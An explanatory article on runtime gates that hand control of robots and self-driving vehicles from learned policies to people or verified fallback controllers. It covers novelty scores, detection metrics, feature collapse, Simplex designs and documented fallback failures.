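# Learned novelty and failure scores as triggers for handing over control in robots and self-driving vehicles

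## What a handoff gate does and how it can err

A handoff gate is a rule that decides, several times a second, whether a learned model keeps control of a robot or vehicle. The rule compares a numerical score with a threshold. If the score is above the threshold, a person or a simpler controller takes over, or the machine makes a safe stop. Otherwise, the learned model stays in control. Engineers build gates because learned models can behave erratically on inputs unlike their training data, which researchers call "out-of-distribution" inputs, and no training set covers everything that a street or a kitchen may contain. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) called coping with such inputs a largely unsolved challenge and noted that the field has no agreed definition of them.

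A gate's parts include a policy, a score and a threshold. The *policy* is the learned component that turns observations, such as camera images and joint angles, into actions. It may be one network that runs from image to motor command, or a chain of modules for perception, prediction and planning, in which case the gate may watch only one module. The *score* is either a novelty score, which grows as an input departs from the training data, or a failure score, which estimates how likely the policy is to fail or to depart from what an expert would do. The *threshold* usually comes from a set of held-out runs, called a calibration set.

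The remaining part is the recipient of control. A driver in the seat receives a takeover request. A remote assistant sends advice from elsewhere, which the vehicle may accept or reject. A fallback controller is simpler than the policy, and in some designs engineers have verified it mathematically. The machine may instead stop. A road vehicle's stop should end in a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state, and where it stops also matters. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) gives vacant road shoulders as a target for cars and empty flat roofs for drones.

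### One decision cycle

A hypothetical delivery robot travels on pavements at 1.2 metres per second and makes ten decisions a second. Its policy was trained on a year of runs in one town. The robot rounds a corner where a collapsed inflatable arch, an object absent from its training data, lies across the pavement.

The first layers of the policy, called the encoder, compress each camera frame into a few hundred numbers, called features. The later layers use the features to propose an action, in this case continuing straight ahead. At the same time, a small added network computes a novelty score from the same features. The score is usually around 0.2 on ordinary pavement, but now it is 0.7. The gate averages the last five scores so that a single frame of glare does not stop the robot. The average exceeds the gate's threshold of 0.6 on the fifth frame, after the robot has rolled about half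 a metre closer. The gate then discards the proposed action and gives control to a fallback controller, which brakes. A remote assistant looks at the video and suggests a path around the arch. The robot checks the path against its range sensors, accepts it and follows it. The policy resumes control once the score has dropped.

The half metre results from averaging, which is probably still worthwhile. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, compared scores summed over a short window with scores from a single time step, on robot arms and a mobile robot. The single-step scores flagged most of the successful runs as failures and gave only slightly earlier warnings.

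A handoff gate can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a handoff in a run that would have succeeded without it. A missed failure is a failure with no alarm, or with one that comes too late to help. False alarms are hard to count in deployment, because once the robot has braked, nobody can see what the policy would have done. Experimenters avoid this problem by letting the policy finish every run and recording when the alarm would have sounded.

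### Unfamiliar, failing, unsafe

A score can be used to answer three questions: whether the input is unfamiliar, whether the policy will fail, and whether the physical state is about to become unsafe. The answers often agree, as with the arch, but any two of them can differ.

Novelty and failure can occur separately. If a shopkeeper repaints a white wall orange, the novelty score rises, but the robot steers by the kerb and the free ground ahead, so it drives past as before. At a junction the robot has crossed hundreds of times, human operators may have passed a bollard sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. A policy that blends the two habits heads for the bollard, yet the novelty score stays low because nothing in the image is new. Sinha and colleagues draw this distinction in general terms, between distributional shift and functional uncertainty. Distributional shift is a difference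 between the training data and the data met in service. Functional uncertainty concerns where a particular model is competent. It can be high without any shift, because a model fitted to a finite sample may predict badly on cases the sample barely covers.

Failure and danger also don't always occur together. A delivery robot that waits all afternoon at a closed garden gate has failed its task but harmed no one. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) develops monitors to detect this kind of stalled progress, as well as erratic behaviour. Conversely, a robot halfway across a tram line may be about to complete the crossing successfully, but a sudden stop there would be dangerous.

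A novelty score does not measure danger. It can flag an empty square under the first snow of the year, which is unfamiliar but harmless. It will miss a child stepping off the kerb one metre ahead, because the sight is familiar, but a simple rule based on measured distance and speed will catch this emergency. Even after a correct alarm, whether the fallback is safe depends on the physical state. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), a drone's fallback is to land, which does not help above trees or a road. The proposed controller therefore adjusts the normal flight slightly so that the drone can always reach a region where landing is safe.

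Treating novelty as failure can cause many false alarms. Römer and colleagues tested, among other methods, a detector that measures how far the current features lie from the nearest cluster of features seen in successful runs. Over five tasks, only 24% of successful runs passed without an alarm. A gate that interrupts so many good runs is of little use to the people who have to respond to it. Everyday operation might produce fewer false alarms, because the experimenters had deliberately altered block sizes, rope positions and other conditions.

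### Measuring the errors

Suppose the delivery company lets its policy finish 100 runs and records the highest score in each. Twenty runs fail and eighty succeed. In the table below, the last three columns give the values for a threshold set at the lower end of each row's score range.

| Highest score in the run | Failed runs | Successful runs | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
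|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 10 | 2 | 50% | 2.5% | 83% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 6 | 6 | 80% | 10% | 67% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 3 | 12 | 95% | 25% | 49% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 1 | 20 | 100% | 50% | 33% |
| 0 to 0.2 | 0 | 40 | 100% | 100% | 20% |

The *true positive rate*, or recall, is the share of failed runs that raise an alarm. With the threshold at 0.6, it is 16 out of 20, or 80%. The *false positive rate* is the share of successful runs that raise an alarm, here 8 out of 80, or 10%. *Precision* is the share of alarms that precede a real failure, here 16 out of 24. Some papers report the true negative rate, which is one minus the false positive rate, and balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the true positive and true negative rates, here 85%.

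Two other metrics summarize the score across all thresholds. *AUROC* is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counted as half. AUROC is 0.93 for the table, and random scores would give 0.5 on average. *Average precision* is the sum of the precision at each threshold weighted by the recall gained there, which here is 0.50 × 10/12 + 0.30 × 16/24 + 0.15 × 19/39 + 0.05 × 20/60, or about 0.71. The *false positive rate at 95% recall* is measured at the single threshold where the gate catches 95% of failures, and here it is 25%.

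Rare failures affect these numbers differently. If every count in the successful column were ten times larger, AUROC would stay at 0.93 while average precision would fall to about 0.23. The numbers also depend on what a paper counts as a positive. In many novelty benchmarks the positives are unfamiliar inputs, not failed runs, so a high AUROC on such a benchmark is not evidence that the score predicts failure.

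*Detection time* is the moment of the first alarm, usually expressed as a fraction of the run's time limit. An alarm at minute six of a twenty-minute limit gives 0.30. Römer and colleagues compute it only for failed runs that the detector flagged, and warn against reading it alone, since an alarm at the first step of every run would give a perfect detection time. In their chair-pushing task, the cluster detector scored 0.00 on detection time and 0.50 on balanced accuracy, which is what constant alarms would produce. They propose giving each caught failure a credit of one minus its detection time. If the 16 caught failures in the table had a mean detection time of 0.30, the balanced accuracy would fall from 0.85 to 0.73. Even this adjusted score does not measure how many seconds remain before harm, which is what the recipient most needs to know.

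### One model or several

The confidence that a classifier already outputs does not work well as a novelty score. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) explains that this confidence depends on an input's distance from the boundary between classes, rather than its distance from the training data. A network trained to tell pavement from road may therefore label a swimming pool "road" with near certainty.

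An ensemble is the classic remedy. Engineers train, say, five copies of the network from different random starting weights and use their disagreement as the score. The copies agree where the training data determine the answer and tend to disagree elsewhere. This requires five forward passes (runs of an input through a network) and five sets of weights in memory. For a vision-language-action model, a large robot policy that takes images and a written instruction and outputs actions, that can mean storing fifteen billion weights instead of three billion.

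A single-model score comes from one network, perhaps with a small added head or companion network. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, argued that an ensemble's repeated passes make it unsuitable for real-time decisions. Their single-pass model, DUE, ran 3% slower than an ordinary image classifier. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) groups single-model designs into those that model how the training data's features are distributed and those that replace the last layer with one sensitive to distance.

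A designer who computes the score from the policy's own features gives up an independent check, because the score misses whatever those features leave out. The score may also be less accurate, depending on the method. Random network distillation trains a small network to copy a frozen random one on familiar data and uses the copying error as the score. Römer and colleagues cite earlier work in which this method outperformed deep ensembles.

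### Feature collapse

The characteristic weakness of single-model scores is feature collapse, in which the network maps an unfamiliar input to the same features as a familiar one. Let h(x) be the features of input x, and let the score be g(h(x)), where g is any function. If the arch x* and a stretch of clear pavement x have the same features, h(x*) = h(x), then g(h(x*)) = g(h(x)), and no choice of g or threshold can separate them. The policy uses the same features, so it also takes the same action in both scenes. This is harmless if the network has discarded the colour of a wall, but if it has discarded the arch, the robot drives into the arch while the score stays low.

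Collapse arises because training teaches a network to keep the differences between inputs that its task requires, but does little to preserve the others. Van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrated this with two classes of points on a plane. An unconstrained network squeezed the whole plane onto a line, and a point from an empty region landed on top of the class data. They also found a more specific cause in deep kernel learning, where the features feed a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training points. Its training objective includes the penalty log|K + σ²I|, where K holds the similarities between the features of the training points and σ² is the noise level. The determinant shrinks as features line up or bunch together, so reducing the penalty pushes the network towards collapse. A distance-sensitive last layer cannot prevent this on its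 own, as *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) also points out, because the earlier layers have already lost the distances.

The usual repair constrains the encoder so that distances between features stay roughly in proportion to distances between inputs:

L₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x, x′), with L₁ > 0

The lower bound stops different inputs from merging, and the upper bound stops small changes from causing large jumps. Designers approximate these bounds with residual connections, which carry each layer's input forward past the layer, and spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can stretch its input. *Transitional Uncertainty with Layered Intermediate Predictions* (2024) describes such constraints as artificial because networks do not preserve distances on their own.

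van Amersfoort and colleagues measured the effect on a standard test: a network trained on photographs of animals and vehicles must flag photographs of house numbers. One deep kernel method reached an AUROC of 0.498 without the constraint, no better than chance, and 0.959 with it. Another went from 0.876 to 0.958. The constrained and unconstrained versions used different network architectures, so the constraint may not deserve all the credit. The more useful finding for a gate builder is that accuracy on the ordinary task was 93.6% for the network whose novelty score was worthless. Good task performance gives no warning of collapse.

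*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) checks for collapse directly by comparing how densely training features surround familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If the two sets of densities do not overlap, no collapse has occurred. The check covers only the unfamiliar inputs that someone thought to collect. It is also unclear how far results from image benchmarks carry over to robots and vehicles, a concern Sinha and colleagues raise about such datasets generally.

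### Which vehicles expect a person to respond

For road vehicles, the level of driving automation limits who can receive control. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). It defines them by the role the design assigns to the person, so a driver who ignores the road still counts as the driver. The levels apply to motor vehicles on public roads, not to robot arms.

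At Levels 0 to 2, the person drives and must watch the road throughout. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for the standard, explained in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) that a Level 2 driver must be ready to take over at any time, with or without notice. A gate in such a car can add a warning, but the driver must keep watching the road even when it gives none.

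Takeover requests belong to Level 3, where the system drives and a "fallback-ready user" must resume driving when asked. Wendling added that the vehicle has to handle safety- and time-critical situations itself before it hands over control, because a person cannot sensibly take over in the middle of one. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) gives stopping in the lane as an example of what the vehicle may do if the user does not respond. A Level 3 car may sometimes pull over by itself, but this is not guaranteed, for instance on a bridge without a shoulder.

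At Levels 4 and 5 the system must reach a minimal risk condition without human help, within a limited service area at Level 4 and on all roads at Level 5. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road-safety regulator, states that no human driver is needed at either level. A Level 4 vehicle may still call for remote assistance, as in Wendling's example of a double-parked car that it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line. The vehicle remains Level 4 if it carries out the manoeuvre itself on a remote worker's instructions. If the worker steers it with a joystick, that is remote driving, and the vehicle counts as Level 3.

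## Choosing the controller that takes over

When nobody is in the driver's seat and no remote assistant can respond within a second, the gate has to hand control to another automatic controller. Engineers usually arrange the two controllers in a *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha set out in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw (2008) summarised it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of the first and gains the features of the second.

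The high-performance controller, which is unverified and may be a neural network, runs the machine in normal conditions. The safe controller does less, and often only brakes, but engineers can prove how it will behave. At each step, a decision module checks whether the safe controller could still rescue the machine after the high-performance controller's next action. If not, it hands control to the safe controller. The high-performance controller corresponds to the policy, the safe controller to the fallback controller, and the decision module to the gate. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, compare the arrangement to a driving instructor's car with dual controls, in which the learner may drive as long as the instructor can still intervene.

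The proof of safety does not depend on the policy, so engineers can change the policy without repeating the proof. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which the unverified controller was a human. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a tight turn over Arizona, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

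### The recoverable region

The *recoverable region* is the set of states from which the fallback controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. It is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash.

If the fallback controller simply brakes, the region follows from elementary physics. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, use the braking distance v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a is the deceleration. A real vehicle also keeps moving for a time t before the brakes take effect, so the total distance it needs is

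d = v·t + v²/(2a)

A car travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) with a delay of 0.5 s and braking of 5 m/s² covers 5 m during the delay and another 10 m while braking, so it needs 15 m to stop. The state is recoverable if a stationary obstacle is 16 m ahead, but not if it is 14 m ahead. The table shows how the stopping distance changes with the assumptions.

| Speed | Delay | Deceleration | Distance during delay | Braking distance | Total |
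|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0.5 s | 5 m/s² | 2.5 m | 2.5 m | 5 m |
| 10 m/s | 0.5 s | 5 m/s² | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m |
| 20 m/s | 0.5 s | 5 m/s² | 10 m | 40 m | 50 m |
| 10 m/s | 1.0 s | 5 m/s² | 10 m | 10 m | 20 m |
| 10 m/s | 0.5 s | 2.5 m/s² | 5 m | 20 m | 25 m |

The case in the fourth row may occur if the gate averages a score over half a second before it reacts. The case in the last row could be a wet road. If the engineers proved the fallback safe for dry tarmac, the proof does not apply there.

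The gate also has to switch slightly before the boundary, because the policy stays in control until the next check. Suppose the gate checks every 0.1 s and the policy can accelerate the car at up to 2 m/s². Between two checks, the car could move 1.01 m and reach 10.2 m/s, and it would then need 15.5 m to stop. The gate must therefore switch when the obstacle is about 16.5 m away.

For a machine that has to balance or steer, engineers often use a *Lyapunov function*. This function computes a number V from the machine's state, and V keeps falling while the fallback controller runs, much as a pendulum with friction keeps losing energy. If V falls everywhere on the boundary V = 1, a state that starts inside the boundary stays inside while that controller runs.

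Hobbs and colleagues work through the example of a weight on a damped spring. Its position x₁ and velocity x₂ must both stay between −1 and 1. Under the fallback controller, the position changes at the rate x₂ and the velocity at the rate −x₁ − x₂. They choose

V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂²

The derivative of V along the motion is −0.2x₁² − 2x₂², which is negative everywhere except at rest in the centre. The curve V = 1 is an ellipse inside the permitted square, so every state within the ellipse is recoverable. With more than two variables, the ellipse becomes an ellipsoid.

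The ellipse leaves out some recoverable states, so a gate that uses it causes some unnecessary handovers even when the mathematics is correct. For example, if the weight is at rest at x₁ = 0.95, V is 1.08 and the gate switches, although the spring would pull the weight back without breaking either limit.

*Reachability analysis* works out where the machine could go. In the simplest version, the gate simulates the fallback manoeuvre from the current state and checks that the machine reaches a safe state, such as a standstill, without a collision. A stricter version calculates every state the machine could reach, given limits on the errors in its sensors and model. Musau and colleagues do this for a one-tenth-scale racing car. Their gate computes the area the car could occupy over a short period under the policy's command, and the area an opposing car could occupy if it held its speed and direction.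 The fallback takes over if the two areas overlap or if the first touches an obstacle. The safety guarantee no longer holds if the opponent swerves.

Simulating during operation handles changing surroundings better than relying on a region that engineers computed in advance. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that the predictions become more sensitive to noise as the manoeuvre gets longer. If there is no good model, for example of a robot arm folding cloth, experimenters can estimate whether the system can recover by restarting runs from the moment of the alarm.

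### Switching back

In the traditional Simplex design, as Phan and colleagues describe it, the fallback controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. A delivery robot built this way would end its trip at the first alarm. But a gate that returns control as soon as the state re-enters the recoverable region can cause *chatter*. The policy pushes the state over the boundary, the fallback pushes it back, and the two alternate many times a second. Chatter wears out motors and gives passengers an unpleasant ride. Rapid switching can even make a machine unstable when either controller alone would keep it stable.

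The usual remedy is *hysteresis*, a stricter threshold for returning control than for taking it away. Another is a *dwell time*, a minimum period that the fallback must stay in charge. Phan and colleagues suggest two further rules. The gate can simulate the policy for a number of steps and return control only if no new switch would occur in that time, or it can wait until the state is a set distance from the boundary. Both rules also apply to a gate that uses a novelty score, but its simulation would need to predict future camera images, which is much harder than predicting positions and speeds.

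The Neural Simplex design also retrains the policy while the fallback is in control. The network keeps proposing actions, but the machine does not carry them out. Instead, a simulator predicts the result of each action, and the training algorithm penalises those that would have taken the machine out of the recoverable region. When the policy regains control, it should therefore be less likely to repeat its mistake.

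The training signal affects whether a network learns to avoid unrecoverable actions. Phan and colleagues compared two ways of training networks to balance a simulated pendulum. In the first, they replaced each unrecoverable action the network proposed with the fallback's action and trained the network on the replacement. In the second, they penalised the network's proposal and ended the run safely. After a million training steps, they tested each network from 1,000 random starting states. The networks trained on replacements produced an unrecoverable action in every test run, and those trained with penalties produced none. This is probably because the first group never learned which of their own proposals were dangerous. Engineers who plan to retrain on logs of a fallback's interventions should therefore keep the rejected actions in those logs.

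SOTER, a programming framework that Ankush Desai and colleagues introduced in 2019, builds this kind of switching into a robot's software. The programmer wraps an untrusted component, such as a drone's motion planner, in a module with its own fallback and a rule for when to switch to the fallback and when to switch back.

### When nobody can verify the fallback

Some machines need a fallback controller too complex to verify in advance. For example, a group of aircraft on crossing paths cannot simply brake. For such cases, *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with checks during operation.

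At each step, the policy proposes one command. The fallback controller then plans a sequence of commands that starts with this one and ends in a permanently safe state, such as a car parked at the roadside. The gate simulates the sequence. If the sequence is safe, the gate stores it and carries out the first command. If it is unsafe, or if the check takes too long, the gate discards it and carries out the next command from the sequence it stored earlier.

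The machine starts with a safe sequence in storage, and the gate replaces it only with another safe sequence, which proves that a safe sequence is always available. The proof doesn't require the policy or the fallback to be correct. In one simulated case, 15 F-16 aircraft crossed a circle under neural networks that sometimes gave unsafe commands. The networks alone caused a collision, but with the gate the aircraft stayed 1,500 feet apart.

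The gate must still be correct, and it relies on an accurate model of the machine and the disturbances it may meet. This requirement is reasonable for aircraft, because engineers understand their dynamics well, but it is much harder to meet for a delivery robot among pedestrians, since the gate would also have to predict what the pedestrians will do.

### Tests on a pendulum and two ground robots

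In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built two Simplex systems around neural networks. In both, the policy and the fallback ran on one chip but in separate virtual machines, so the fallback should keep working if a crash or cyberattack hits the policy's software.

The first system was a Furuta pendulum, a pole that swings freely at the end of a rotating arm. The policy was a small neural network trained in simulation to keep the pole upright, and the fallback was a conventional linear controller. Every two milliseconds, the gate computed xᵀPx, where x contains the two angles and their speeds and the matrix P sets the shape of an ellipsoid. The gate switched to the fallback when this value reached 1 and returned control to the network only after it fell below 0.1. It also switched to the fallback if the network's output arrived late.

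In the run they plot, a strong push led the network to drive the pole towards instability. The gate switched to the fallback, which steadied the pole, and the network then resumed control. To check the ellipsoid, they sampled its boundary in simulation while varying the model's parameters by 5%, and the fallback recovered from every sampled state. They acknowledge that sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee. They also skipped the one-step prediction that a full guarantee requires, because computing time was limited and the ellipsoid left a generous margin.

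The second system was a wheeled rover that drove itself along a 20-metre corridor with two turns. It measured distances with LiDAR, a laser scanner. Modelling everything that might happen in a corridor would be hard, so the gate used three distance zones. The outermost zone limited speed to 1.5 m/s and the middle one to 1 m/s. In the innermost zone the rover stopped and waited for a person to acknowledge the stop.

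Nesti and colleagues tested the rover in three ways. They commanded it to drive at a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 m/s, and the zones made it slow down and stop in time. They threw a cardboard box in front of it, and the gate triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands, and the rover finished the course without a safety stop, although the gate limited its speed several times. These tests demonstrate the system but don't measure its failure rate. The researchers also kept the side zones small because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor about two metres wide.

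In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) describe a fallback controller for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its planned path on a pavement. The controller steers towards a point one metre ahead on the path, at no more than 0.5 m/s. To map its recoverable region, they simulated the controller from 11,907 starting states on each of 100 random paths. Inside that region, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 m from the path. The slowest recovery took 12.45 s, which they adopted as the dwell time.

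They then tested the gate with a policy whose training they had deliberately cut short. In 30 simulated runs on a square track, the largest deviation from the path was 2.753 m with the policy alone and 0.936 m with the gate. The deviation with the gate exceeded the predicted 0.681 m because the track had sharper turns than the random paths, but the wide margin kept the robot within the 1-metre limit. A long dwell time may prevent chatter, but here it reduced the average speed from 0.805 to 0.500 m/s, which is the fallback's top speed.

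### Replacing the physical state with a novelty score

All these gates react to physical quantities such as angles, speeds and distances. None checks whether the policy's input is unfamiliar, and Nesti and colleagues leave novelty detection to future work. An engineer might keep the same fallback but let a learned novelty score decide when to switch, which would change the guarantee.

A state-based gate guarantees that a machine starting inside the recoverable region stays safe, whatever the policy does. If a novelty score triggers the handover instead, the machine is guaranteed to stay safe after an alarm only if the alarm sounds while the machine is still inside that region. The guarantee does not cover runs in which the alarm comes too late or never sounds.

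Suppose the car in the braking example approaches a fallen arch and the novelty score crosses its threshold when the arch is 12 m away. The car covers 5 m before the brakes take effect, which leaves 7 m to slow down. It hits the arch at √(100 − 2 × 5 × 7), or about 5.5 m/s. A benchmark that only checks whether the alarm came before the failure would count this as a success. In the earlier example of 100 delivery runs, the alarm sounded in 16 of the 20 failed runs. If four of those alarms came after the robot had left the recoverable region, the proof would cover only 12 of the 20.

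In experiments reported in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, 2020), a learned switch consistently outperformed a hand-engineered one. But the original guarantee would not apply again until someone verified the learned switch.

A safer design keeps the state-based gate and adds the novelty score as a second trigger. The fallback is safe from anywhere inside the recoverable region, so an early handover does not weaken the proof. The score can only add handovers, so its errors can delay the task but not make it less safe. This holds only if the fallback is as safe in practice as in the proof, and only for hazards that the state-based gate can measure.

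A vehicle's position can be difficult to measure, as Boeing's experimental system for taxiing aircraft shows. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline, and the steering follows this estimate. If the estimate is wrong, a gate that uses it to choose a controller will have the wrong position too. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used a flight simulator to search automatically for such errors. They found conditions in which the aircraft strayed far from the centreline or left the runway. Retraining the network using these results removed several of the failures, but not all.

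The avionics company Collins Aerospace built a gate around Boeing's system. According to its slides, *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), the gate combines several different monitors that use conventional algorithms, which engineers can verify. Some monitors check for network outputs that are out of bounds or inconsistent. Others check the aircraft's physical state, such as its position on the runway. The gate also has to avoid unnecessary stops on the runway. In the same slides, the company questions whether engineers can make the monitors and the fallback easier to verify than the network, a doubt that applies to the whole approach.

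Collins Aerospace demonstrated the gate on a network with a simulated defect, and the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. The engineers chose the defect themselves, so the demonstration gives no estimate of how many unexpected defects the gate would catch. *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, a later work by the company's Darren Cofer, presents results from a flight test of a similar gate around a collision-avoidance network.

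The taxiing gate followed the 2017 edition of F3269, a standard from the international standards body ASTM for limiting the behaviour of complex aircraft functions (Cofer, *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*). Hobbs and colleagues call F3269 ASTM's first standard for run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft. It builds on the Simplex architecture and allows several fallbacks, such as one to avoid the ground and another to avoid other aircraft. A later edition also allows designs that gradually modify the policy's commands instead of switching controllers.

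### Keeping a fallback available while a slower model decides

A novelty score can raise an alarm within milliseconds, but it cannot show what is unusual or whether it matters. A large language model may be able to determine both, but it takes longer, and the robot keeps moving in the meantime. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a way to combine the two.

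During normal operation, the robot continually plans its route together with several escape manoeuvres, each ending in a different safe area. It only takes actions that keep these options feasible. When the fast detector raises an alarm, the robot follows the escape plans for K steps, where K is the longest time the slow model may take. If the robot makes ten decisions a second and the model needs up to two seconds, K is 20. The plans share these K steps, so the robot can begin before the model has chosen among them. If the model selects an escape, the robot reaches its safe area within T + 1 steps of the alarm, where T is the length of the plan. The robot generally slows down during the K steps, because a slower robot can keep more options open.

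This design accounts for the delay after an alarm, but its guarantee starts only when the alarm is raised. If the fast detector misses the anomaly, the slow model never examines it. The guarantee also ensures only that the robot reaches the area the slow model chose, which may be a poor choice.

Later work addresses the choice of safe area. For example, *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) proposed road shoulders and flat roofs as targets. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer with a verified safe controller for machines that use large language or vision-language-action models. In this design, the models help to interpret scenes and prepare plans but do not control the machine directly. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not test a working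 system.

### Fallbacks that fail or cause harm

A fallback offers little protection if it depends on the same sensor as the policy. Nesti and colleagues built a rover whose policy, fallback and gate all use the same LiDAR distances. They chose LiDAR because it measures distance directly and works in poor light. But if the laser passes through a glass door, the policy may drive the rover towards it while the gate registers open space.

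Auto GCAS does not start a recovery if a subsystem it relies on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit might lead it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. This rule is reasonable for an F-16, which usually has a conscious pilot. A driverless car also needs a fallback that works without the failed sensor. It could carry out a stopping manoeuvre stored before the failure, as in the Black-Box Simplex design, although other road users may have moved since then.

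Unnecessary interventions can also make people abandon a gate. In a study during the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot expected that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The developers therefore asked pilots to dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. Based on these tests, the developers decided that the system should intervene only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before recovery became impossible. The system could wait that long because the manoeuvre is simple and its physics is well understood. A gate with a noisy novelty score needs a larger margin, so it will interrupt more often.

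Even a timely and technically correct fallback can injure someone. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). Cruise later said its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. In the recall that followed, the company changed the software so that the car would stay still after a crash of this kind.

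A collision detector rather than a novelty score triggered that manoeuvre, but a gate that hands over to an automatic pullover has the same weakness. Pulling over is safe only if nobody is under or beside the vehicle, which the software may misjudge in an unusual event. Designers can reduce the risk by setting conditions for each fallback. Auto GCAS, for instance, does not pull up during landing or aerial refuelling, and its developers ranked "do no harm" above preventing collisions. A car could stay where it is after any impact until a person has checked around it, unless it has stopped on a railway crossing. For a less urgent alarm, slowing down may be better than stopping, and Richter and Roy's navigation robot switches to a more cautious planner when its surroundings look unfamiliar.

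## Using reconstruction error to spot unfamiliar scenes in robot navigation

An *autoencoder* is a neural network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained only on images from a robot's normal runs learns to rebuild similar scenes well but usually rebuilds other scenes badly. The difference between an image and its rebuilt copy, called the reconstruction error, can therefore serve as a novelty score. The autoencoder is normally a small network separate from the policy and works from the camera image, so its score does not depend on which features the policy has kept.

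### Compressing, rebuilding and measuring the error

The first half of the network, the encoder, turns the image into a short list of numbers called a code. The second half, the decoder, turns the code back into an image. *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* (Chen, Yoon and Shao, 2019) used road images of 9,600 pixels and a code of 16 numbers. Because 16 numbers are too few to copy the image, the network has to rely on what the training images have in common, such as the line of the kerb. If a collapsed arch appears on the pavement, the decoder tends to produce a blur or ordinary pavement in its place.

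The usual measure of the error is the mean squared error:

E(x) = (1/K) · Σₖ (x[k] − y[k])²

Here x[k] is the brightness of pixel k in the camera image, y[k] is its brightness in the rebuilt image, and K is the number of pixels. Training reduces the average E over the normal images. In use, the gate computes E for each new frame and treats the frame as novel if E exceeds a threshold.

Engineers can set the threshold by computing E for each training image and choosing the value that 99% of the images fall below. *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang, 2021) contrasts this with an older rule based on the largest error of any training image. Under the older rule, one training frame shot through a smeared lens could raise the threshold for every later run.

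The percentile rule sets the threshold so that about 1% of familiar frames exceed it. At ten frames a second, a gate that reacts to single frames would therefore interrupt every ten seconds on average, even in familiar scenes. The rate may be higher in service because the threshold is set on the same images used to train the network. Held-out runs give a more realistic threshold.

### A robot that slows down in unfamiliar places

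Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, used reconstruction error to decide how far a robot should trust a neural network. In his 2017 doctoral thesis, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning*, Richter explains that most navigation planners restrict the robot to the parts of the map it has already observed. This is safe but slow. A camera image often contains clues about space beyond the range at which the robot can measure geometry reliably, and a network can learn to use them.

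The robot was a model race car that drove along hallways. A neural network predicted collisions from the camera images, and an autoencoder trained on the same kind of images checked whether each new image was familiar. The robot relied on the network's predictions while the reconstruction error stayed below the 99th percentile of the training errors. Above that threshold, it reverted to a safe prior, a cautious behaviour that needs no training data.

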